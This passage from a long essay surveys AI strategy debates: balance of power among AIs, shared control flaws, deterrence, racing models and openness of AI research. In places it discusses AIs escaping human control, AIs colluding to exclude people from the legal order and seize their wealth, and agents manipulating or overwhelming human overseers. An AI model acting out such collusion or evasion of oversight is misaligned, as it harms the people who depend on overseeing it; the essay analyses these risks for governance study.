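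The leading companies' models were close in ability in 2026, though a fast takeoff could turn a lead of a few weeks into an enormous lead in ability. Even a slow takeoff would not make equality permanent. Bostrom noted that one AI or coalition might make a breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, and a balance of power would have to survive every such discovery. A balance with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

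Bostrom suggested that anyone who wanted evenly matched AIs might do better to have one developer build them all. That developer could test its AIs against one another and hold back the strongest, whereas competing companies all try to get ahead. But AIs from one developer would probably be very similar, and nobody would hold the developer in check. The plan gives up the main attraction of having many AIs, which is that people don't have to trust any single group.

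### Attack, defence and shared flaws

If five equally capable AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that several escape depends on whether each has its own flaws or they all share the same one.

| Source of the risk | At least one AI fails | At least three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half separate flaws, half a shared flaw | 28% | 5% |
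| One shared flaw | 10% | 10% |

If attack is much easier than defence, one failure may be enough for a catastrophe, and five AIs with separate flaws are about four times as dangerous as one AI. If a majority of obedient AIs can contain the rest, a catastrophe requires three of the five to fail, and the five are more than ten times as safe as one. In both cases, five AIs that share a single flaw are exactly as dangerous as one.

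In Bostrom's example of a cheap and devastating microorganism, a single failure to stop it would be disastrous. He thought attack might also have the advantage in cyberwarfare, nanotechnology or drone warfare, or in some technology that only superintelligent AIs would develop. Nobody can check that last possibility in advance, and good defences against most of these technologies would not stop an attack with one of the others.

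People have the most experience with attack and defence in cybersecurity, where each side has advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and each flaw it repairs is gone for good. An attacker needs to find only one remaining flaw. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warned that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. They also pointed to the delay between discovering a flaw and repairing it.

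The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much this delay matters. Microsoft had released a patch for most of the affected versions of Windows two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England.

AI could make delays in installing software repairs more dangerous even if it helps attackers and defenders equally to write software. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a published repair, and attackers need 30 days to study the repair and work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 59. Installing repairs automatically would remove most of the danger, so the attackers' advantage results partly from how people maintain their computers. Slow maintenance would still be a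 serious weakness if AIs improve within months, because hospitals take decades to replace their equipment.

Bostrom's worry about shared flaws has become more pressing since he wrote. He pointed out that AIs copied from one template, or slightly modified from it, might all have the same control flaw. Openness could make this more likely, because laboratories that can use one another's code have less reason to develop their own. Nearly all leading systems are now transformers trained on much of the same text, and some have also been trained on one another's answers. Openness can therefore add developers while making their AIs more alike, and Bostrom could not tell whether AIs would become more or less diverse overall.

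AIs with no flaw in common could still fail together because of how they affect one another. Bostrom's example was the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment firm's program began selling about $4 billion of stock futures, at a rate that rose with trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss.

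These programs were very simple, and each did roughly what its owner wanted. They competed with one another, but this made the fall worse. Futures prices steadied only after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Bostrom expected that AIs able to plan and to reason about one another could fail together in new ways.

### Whether AIs would side with one another

Competition among AIs would not necessarily benefit people. Modern humans once shared the planet with other human species, such as the Neanderthals. Bostrom observed that rivalry among modern humans did little to help those species prosper in the long run.

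In "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that if robots obeyed the law, people could be in a much better position than Neanderthals, who had no property that a modern human court would protect. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak ones that would stay below them in status. At a workshop the same week, most of about two dozen experts thought it very important that robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point, which was to have a law that robots and people could both accept.

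Hanson argued that while robots are only about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and to settle disputes peacefully. Once robots are far more capable, people will be like pensioners, with few skills to sell, and will mostly need neighbours who respect their savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings today could support many descendants as long as their property rights remain secure.

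Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about that condition in December 2008. Yudkowsky said it was much easier to show that AIs would not race ahead of one another than to show that AIs as a group would not race ahead of people. He thought that unless AIs innately cared about people, writing slow and defenceless humans out of the legal system would be "a trivial coordination problem" for them, and every AI would gain. Hanson replied, as he did about ems, that AIs would need the legal system themselves, and that exterminating one group without damaging that system would be far from easy. He also asked why AIs should be completely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed them to be friendly.

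Yudkowsky and Hanson then disagreed about how selfish beings cooperate. Yudkowsky believed that human economies depend on a sense of honour, and that without it police officers would routinely rob and shoot bus passengers. Hanson answered that economists understand quite well how selfish beings can cooperate, and that an economy of such beings would need only somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky was still confident that AIs could cooperate. An AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, which no human investor can do. He feared that AIs would cooperate so well that they could easily exclude people.

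This disagreement depends on how the AIs' risk in seizing people's wealth compares with what they would gain. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth and the AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized the people's share, they would own everything, but they would add a risk *q* that their own legal order collapses and they lose it all. On average, they would gain only if *q* is smaller than *h*. If people own 30 per cent of all wealth, the AIs could gain even at a risk of 29 per cent, but if people own 1 per cent, the risk would have to be below 1 per cent. People might therefore be safer with a small share of a vast economy than with a large share. Yudkowsky in effect thought *q* would be close to zero, because AIs that can read one another's code could agree to act against people and trust one another to go no further.

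AIs might also hesitate because every AI model soon becomes slow compared with its successors, so a rule that lets the fast rob the slow would eventually threaten the AIs that had adopted it. They could avoid this with a rule that applied only to biological humans. That would be harder if people and AIs owned most companies jointly, since the AIs could not take the people's shares without disrupting their own businesses. Hanson's argument is also stronger if the law protects AIs as well as people, because an AI that can't own anything or go to court has less to lose when the courts stop working.

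In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science fiction writer David Brin relied on rivalry among AIs more than on their respect for law. He thought preaching would not restrain the worst machines, just as it had never restrained the worst tyrants, and that clever AIs would find loopholes in any built-in code of ethics, as lawyers do. His remedy for a dangerous AI was to create more AIs that were independent of one another, roughly equal, and motivated to hold one another accountable. He approved of OpenAI because it aimed to keep AI research transparent and accountable. He thought AI projects developed in secret, such as Wall Street's trading programs, were the most likely to go badly.

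Brin hoped that competing AIs would want people as allies. Even if people were slow and dull by comparison, they might have resources that could decide a contest between two rivals, and if one AI tried to trick them, another could warn them. He admitted that this sounded "iffy" but asked what other leverage people would have. People would have this leverage for as long as they controlled things that AIs need, such as power stations and chip factories, but it would weaken as AIs learned to run these without them.

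Brin's examples of successful competition were markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. All of them depend on rules, and in most of them somebody can punish rule-breakers. Bostrom compared a world of AIs without a strong state to a less encouraging precedent, 17th-century Europe, which had no such authority. The AIs would be the great powers, and human populations would be little principalities that seek safety by joining the winning side. Many small German states survived the Thirty Years' War and lasted until Napoleon's time, but the war killed millions of their people.

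Great powers can also preserve a balance at the expense of a weaker neighbour. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain too much over the others. The partitions preserved the balance among the three but ended Poland's existence as an independent state for more than a century.

### Someone to enforce the rules

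Bostrom also described assumptions under which openness and having many AIs would help solve the control problem. One is that AIs with different goals make the world safer, even if they share the same design. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals. A single developer would probably build only one AI, or give all its AIs the same goal, because an AI with a different goal would not be working purely for the developer. Another assumption is that no AI or coalition of AIs is strong enough to seize control. The AIs would then have to compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, much as companies do now.

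Having different goals probably would not be enough to make AIs hold one another in check. It could make a conspiracy less likely, but it would not repair a shared flaw in how the AIs learn their goals. Bostrom also worried about the role of the state. Companies compete peacefully because a government can fine them, break them up or imprison their managers. Without a state strong enough to do the same to AIs, he doubted that a balance among them would last or that people would do well under it.

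Hanson's 2008 proposal relied on courts and insurers. He compared AI developers to people who keep pit bulls, and argued that both should have to show they could pay for plausible damage, perhaps by buying insurance. The insurer would test the AI and slow its development where necessary. Developers that feared losing the race could also exchange shares, so that each would profit if another won.

This would work well for moderate harms but badly for a catastrophe that costs more than anyone could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It therefore has one-hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Insurance can't make up the difference if no insurer has $100 trillion, and nobody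 could collect after a disaster that killed everyone. Hanson also recognised that the plan would fail if Yudkowsky was right that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out a much more detailed system of rules for AIs that trade with one another. It deals with groups of *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. One agent might search for a company's financial reports, a second extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth direct the others. Such a group could eventually match humans' general abilities even if no member could do so alone. A thousand separate agents might therefore act as one power, so counting AIs would be a poor way to tell whether power is balanced.

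Under this proposal, every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic *circuit breakers* would slow or stop trading when activity became abnormal, as the exchange's pause did in the Flash Crash. The rules would also limit how much computing power any agent or group could accumulate. Some limits would be secret, because agents would probably learn to stay just below a known one.

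Tomašev and colleagues thought that a market of many agents might be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because overseers can record what agents do to one another more easily than they can understand the reasoning inside a single system. This is a good reason to prefer many agents only if the records reveal the agents' plans. They also note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by watching the market. Agents that are copies of one model might find it even easier to act together. An AI judge that runs on the same model as the agents might also make the same mistakes as they do.

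People would have the final say over important actions, but agents could manipulate them or send them more requests than they had time to read. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones on price unless customers would pay more for a certified agent. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledged that developers had not yet fully worked out many of these measures in practice. They proposed combining several layers of protection, which would be robust if the layers failed for largely unrelated reasons.

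The most basic difficulty is that the rules need a central authority that registers agents, watches them and can shut them down. Tomašev and colleagues warned that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture this authority, then disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. A state strong enough to control every AI in its territory would therefore solve the problem of keeping those AIs in check, but it would worsen the political problem of preventing a government from abusing its power. Its citizens would also still have to worry about AIs in other countries.

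### Deterrence between states

No authority can enforce rules on the most powerful states, so Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that these states restrain one another. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would try. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the possible means of sabotage as cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres and even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure they need.

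If it worked, this would help keep states roughly equal, because a leader could not safely use its lead to get much further ahead. It would also slow the most dangerous projects, whereas an ordinary arms race speeds them up. But it would do nothing to ensure that the AIs on either side obeyed the people who built them.

Deterrence has demanding requirements. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states need clear red lines that they can monitor and have communicated to one another, such as a ban on training a model above a certain level of hacking ability. A state that threatens sabotage must be able and willing to carry it out. The sabotage must do enough damage to matter, and the other side must weigh losses and gains as expected.

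Monitoring may be the hardest part of MAIM. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone would notice, but MAIM requires a state to notice research before it produces a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that states would find this harder than MAIM's proponents admitted. The recent study of Anthropic supports that view, since even METR's staff, with access to internal data, could only roughly estimate how much AI progress had sped up there. A foreign intelligence service would usually know much less, so it might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one until it was too late.

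The threat may not be believable either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher who had earlier criticised MAIM with two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, argued that neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Few governments would start a nuclear war over a training run whose results they could not predict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warned that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Better cyberdefence would help AIs keep one another in check, but it could therefore make deterrence between states more dangerous.

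Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the plan against its critics. They argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine. They wanted to add measures that would make such threats more predictable and less likely to start a war. This is a reasonable answer to people who think states could ignore the problem, but a state that feels compelled to attack can still misjudge what its rival is doing.

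Even successful deterrence might only delay AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that sabotage could stop progress permanently, though sabotage might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. States could use that time to negotiate common limits and inspections, which would provide some of the information that deterrence requires. An agreement strong enough to prevent any member from building a dominant AI would also bring the world closer to a singleton, at least where AI is concerned.

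## How openness changes the race

Under MAIM, states would stay level because each threatened to sabotage any that got too far ahead. Publishing research might keep rivals level without threats, since a project that can read the leader's work has less to discover. Whether this would stop anyone from dominating depends on how progress happens. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this in November 2008, in the comments on "Total Tech Wars", Hanson's post against describing new technologies as wars.

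### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

Yudkowsky described three landscapes a technology might have. On smooth ground, no party can take everything, even if all parties keep their discoveries secret. On steep ground, secrecy lets one party pull ahead through compound interest until it dominates the rest, but if everyone shares, even the leading party controls only a small fraction of progress. Where there are cliffs, even if the parties trade all their progress up to some date, one of them can still make a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world.

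| Landscape | If nobody shares | If everybody shares |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | One party dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Cliffs | One party can dominate | One party can still dominate |

Sharing discoveries can keep rivals level when progress is gradual, but not when one discovery gives its owner a large and sudden lead. If two parties start level, and one improves its technology by 5 per cent a month and the other by 2 per cent, the faster party will be about 32 times ahead after ten years. If each had adopted the other's discoveries, they would still be level. But suppose a single discovery could make its owner a thousand times more capable within a week. Ten years of sharing would bring both parties close to that discovery, and whichever made it first would still have a week to use it alone.

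Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep, while AI naturally had cliffs. He also pointed out that a party could leave the sharing arrangement and keep reading what the others published while it built private advantages. It might then take over without any sudden discovery.

Under his scheme, Hanson's warning that talk of a technology war can be self-fulfilling applies only on steep ground, where expectations decide the outcome because people who expect a war stop sharing. On smooth ground, no one wins even if people are fearful and secretive, and where there are cliffs, someone wins even if people trust each other. Hanson replied that someone who thought AI far more extreme than every earlier technology needed "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not yet seen one.

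The short lags between AI companies in 2026 look more like a smooth or steep landscape than one with a cliff. But the lags are weak evidence about the last stage of the race, because a cliff would be invisible until somebody reached it. The landscapes also leave out what the parties might give up to win.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of how teams sacrifice safety for speed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

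Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most 1, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, the weaker team could win by choosing one just below 0.4. It would then have almost a 0.4 chance of a success worth 1, which is better than a 0.6 chance of a rival's success worth 0.5. So the stronger team has to lower its safety level to 0.4. The weaker team would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and would gain nothing by it. The stronger team therefore wins with a safety level of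 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

In general, the winner's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If publication halved the gap in the example to 0.1, safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. If enmity also fell by half, safety would return to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries, building trust and merging projects as ways to reduce enmity. By this formula, openness makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it narrows the gap.

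The table shows the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the model's formulas with *µ* set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

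More enmity makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. When every team's capability is known to all, a leader with a rival close behind can see that it has to cut its precautions. This result concerns openness about capabilities. Publishing code would instead lower *µ*, by making the teams more alike. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, reducing *µ* from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent.

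The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts. Every team chooses its safety level once, and nobody can stop, react to a rival or sign an agreement. The value of a disaster is also fixed, so the model can't show whether a worse one would make the teams more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe they would share, because the prospect of coming second removes so much of the value of waiting.

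### What a narrow lead rules out

In his paper on openness, Bostrom expected open development to produce a closer race at the end, with more competitors near the front. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data.

The leader in such a race cannot pause without risking its lead. Some safety work may depend on the details of the rest of the system, and so have to wait until that is finished. Bostrom imagined a case in which designing, building and testing the controls takes six more months. A team that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but a team that is only two months ahead would lose its place to a less careful one, and perhaps also its chance to influence what happens next.

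Having more teams in the race makes this worse, because only one has to go ahead without safeguards, and twenty teams would find it harder than two to agree to wait.

Even if adding controls caused no delay, they might make the AI less effective. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with a large advantage could accept the slower AI for a while and look for better methods. If there were no better methods, it could use the time to arrange worldwide coordination, for instance by forming a singleton, and keep the more efficient but unsafe designs off the market permanently. Openness makes a singleton less likely, so it also makes this solution less likely.

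The harm from publishing depends on how large the lead would have been without it. In the spring of 2026, leads were only a few weeks, so none of the top companies could have paused for six months and been sure of staying in front. Publishing everything would have done little of the harm Bostrom worried about, because the companies had little slack to lose. Publishing would matter more if one company later moved well ahead.

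Bostrom weighed these dangers against one clear political benefit: a close race makes it harder for one developer to keep all the benefits of AI. He thought this could justify openness for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Almost 1 per cent of them die each year, so they would gain if openness brought life-saving AI sooner. And if a future civilisation is enormously rich, a person gains far more from getting any share of its wealth than from enlarging that share. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about the added risk of a disaster that prevented them from existing.

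Nick Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of AI progress, and was unsure whether it would speed progress up or slow it down. Free exchange saves researchers from repeating one another's work. But if law or custom forced companies to publish, they would find it harder to profit from their discoveries and might spend less on research.

### If every laboratory published everything

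That loss of profit could be an advantage if the main danger is haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and would all lose everything in a catastrophe. In the model, delay gives safety research more time, so a laboratory keeps waiting as long as another month would reduce the risk enough to justify what it would lose by waiting.

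Laboratories that made this choice together would keep waiting while each month of delay removed more than 0.25 percentage points of accumulated risk, because they would give up only some interest on their future profits. A single racing laboratory would wait only if each month removed more than about 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, with its rivals bearing the rest, and may lose the prize if it waits. The possible loss of the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

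If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so none could win by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all three, so its effect on the danger would be proportional to its effect on the arrival date. Each laboratory would then have the same reason to slow down as the group. Gan calculates that the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, while under a common rule it takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. Complete openness would slow the laboratories to the same pace as the common rule.

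The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and from Gan's own assumptions. At the slow pace, laboratories would nearly stop capability research, cutting its share of their computing power from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent. Gan's reasoning reverses Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom's careful leader needs a lead in order to pause, whereas laboratories in Gan's model hurry because they can gain a lead, which perfect openness would make impossible.

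Gan assumes that the laboratories are identical and all fear the catastrophe, whereas Bostrom expected a large field to include somebody who did not. A single laboratory that dismissed the danger would keep advancing the shared frontier, and everyone else would face the consequences.

In practice, openness is also incomplete. Gan notes that a delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, that laboratories would keep some work private, and that foreign competitors would read what was published. Partial openness could increase the risk by attracting more competitors without removing the reward for speed. In the model, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

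### Chips or one last idea

Openness also affects who is likely to win. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, power goes to whoever owns the most computers. Money can buy computers, many countries have them, and governments can control them to some extent. Openness would then favour states and companies that are already rich. Bostrom thought one firm was more likely to find a crucial algorithm alone than to buy most of the world's computing power. People who feared an unknown laboratory more than existing governments might therefore welcome openness.

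The opposite happens if there are already plenty of computers and only one idea is missing. In a footnote, Bostrom gave a simple model in which building an AI takes several key ideas, and researchers find each at random. If a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any particular idea in time, a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If the AI needs five ideas and everybody works in secret, the group has about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five, while the lone researcher has a chance of less than one in 100,000.

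If open research has already supplied four of the five, the group still has a 63 per cent chance of finding the last one, but the lone researcher's chance is now 9.5 per cent. Ten people working separately would have a 63 per cent chance between them, the same as the group. Secrecy gives a large organisation an advantage far beyond its size, and openness removes it. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how publishing research to prevent a small group from taking control of the future could help one do so.

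As long as AI research depends on chips for experiments, openness mainly helps organisations with large data centres. This could change quickly if better algorithms let a small group do with rented computers what now takes a giant company. Yudkowsky's cliffs are an extreme version of this, in which the last idea matters more than all the hardware.

### Code, safety methods, goals and capabilities

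A laboratory can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. Krakovna separated technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She thought papers and data were both more useful to science and less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. Releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. She suggested publishing the part that states what the AI is supposed to aim for, which would let outsiders check whose values it served, and withholding the part that makes it good at achieving those aims.

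This works only if the goal is written in a separate piece of code. Today's language models learn their behaviour in training, so a published statement of what a company wants does not prove what its model will do.

Bostrom thought the right amount of technical openness might depend on how far away dangerous AI is. If it is decades away, rivals will learn today's discoveries long before the race ends anyway. A laboratory could publish early, for the ordinary benefits of open science, and become secretive later. But a laboratory that is free to stop publishing has not promised to share its results, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness. A binding promise would reassure competitors that they would benefit even if they lost, which would give them less reason to cut corners on safety.

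Sharing can also be one side of a bargain. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leader gives a competitor some technical discoveries, and in return the competitor does not pursue a more dangerous technology. The shared discoveries help to enforce the deal because they keep the competitor strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks it. When the prize for winning is high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

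Publishing safety methods seems the easiest kind of openness to justify. Bostrom called openness about them "unambiguously good", at least if it did not reveal too much else. He also wanted outsiders to take part in safety research, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works well. They get constant feedback on how well it works but much less on its safety. Independent researchers might correct this bias, and might care more about the public than about profit.

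His exception has turned out to be important. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research can also make AI more capable or help one rival catch up with another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), about cooperation between government AI safety institutes, treats sharing detailed test methods as a borderline case. Sharing them would let more institutes test for dangerous abilities, but leaked methods could help criminals bring out those abilities.

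A warning can help a competitor even if it contains no technical details. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the flaws. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity soon afterwards, though public records don't show whether it was responding to Anthropic.

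*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that may issue a warning and a competitor that may respond by speeding up. Advanced projects are more likely to discover dangers, so a warning suggests that the laboratory is ahead. Laboratories with valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Paying them to report produces more warnings, but it also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one. A laboratory whose only gain from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too will warn only when the warning lowers the risk of an accident more than the competitor's response raises it. If outsiders pay it to warn, it may do so even when the overall risk rises.

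Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals and governance because it helps projects whose aims many people share. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help society prepare but also show a government exactly when to take over a leading project. Publishing code would make nationalisation harder, because a government can't easily seize something that exists in many countries. *Racing to the Precipice* implied that competitors take more risks when they know one another's capabilities.

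### Rivals that can see one another slow down

That implication depends on the assumption that teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a game in which two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and only further advances create a risk of disaster. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that reaches it knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

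Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, it may prefer to keep going until it sees the other stop. Somewhat better monitoring reduces the loss from waiting, which can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, though very fast monitoring restores it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. They then assume that a firm can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. If the danger is low, the firms race regardless of what they can see. If it is high enough, they can hold back even when the delay is long. At intermediate levels of danger, they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before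 anyone notices.

These results support openness about what a laboratory's unreleased models can do. They give no reason to publish the code or weights, because a rival does not need them to see whether the laboratory has slowed down.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", reached a similar position by different reasoning. He had thought openness was bad for humanity because it would cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he wrote that he had changed his mind. He now thought the race was largely happening anyway, and that competitors would go about as fast as they could whether or not a company announced its progress.

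Secrecy would also fail to keep out the competitors who mattered most. He expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. The Manhattan Project had hidden the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected them to hide human-level AI for longer while using it to build something better. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the new systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that these people wrongly believed to be safe. If they were right about its safety, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. He had once hoped that good people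 would build such an AI first, but he had come to think that even they would be tempted to abuse that power.

He opposed releasing the weights because terrorists could use them. As a compromise, he proposed that companies publish the abilities of their best internal systems and their reasons for thinking them safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety arguments. Bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought officials would exaggerate this harm, since foreign spies would already know most of it. He was not confident in the argument, and was even less confident in the particular policies.

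One reader objected that publicity would not spread power, because whoever chooses a superintelligent AI's goals has the power. The reader argued that a president who understood this would take control of the project or manipulate any democratic process for choosing the goals. The objection is strong against the hope that informed citizens would get an equal say, but weaker against Kokotajlo's more modest claim that a secret seizure of power is harder when thousands of people know what the AI can do.

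Kokotajlo's claim about the race answers only part of Bostrom's case. If competitors are already working as hard as they can, an announcement can't make them work harder. But published code would still help them catch up, and the leader would lose the time it needed for safety work. Kokotajlo avoids this difficulty because he would keep the code and weights secret. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less about technical openness than Kokotajlo's change of mind might suggest.

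The claim that competitors will race regardless may also be too strong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported him. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit the speed of development. If they ever agree on such a limit, each will have to know what the others are building before they release it.

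## What the case for open AI assumed in 2015 and 2016

Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to reveal what their systems could do while keeping the code secret. OpenAI's co-chairs had promised much more openness in December 2015. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the lab developed would be available to everyone. He expected its AI to surpass human intelligence one day, and said it would then be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google".

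### The argument Musk and Altman gave Levy

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. In the passages that Alexander quoted in *Should AI Be Open?*, Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit". Altman answered that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He contrasted this with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, which nothing could counteract if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

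Altman's answer depends on four premises, and earlier theory bears on all of them.

| Premise | The founders' words | What supports it | What threatens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release keeps many users near parity | "available to everyone" | Hanson's view that competitors copy one another's innovations | A takeoff that makes a small lead enormous; unequal hardware |
| Users control their AIs | "an extension of individual human will" | A takeoff slow enough for developers to correct mistakes | The control problem |
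| Most users mean well | "most humans are good" | Everyday experience | Competition that pushes decent people into doing harm |
| The many can contain the few | "the collective force of humanity" | Brin's rival AIs; Hanson's courts | Weapons that favour attack; flaws that many AIs share |

In the same interview, Altman weakened the premise about parity by saying that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Publication would therefore give everyone the same starting point, but a company with more computers could add private improvements to what OpenAI published and stay ahead. This was one way Yudkowsky had expected a party to break out of a sharing arrangement.

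Altman accepted that an AI might disobey and relied on the other AIs to stop it. That works only if most AIs remain under control. But OpenAI meant to give everyone the same software, which makes shared flaws more likely, a risk Bostrom soon warned about.

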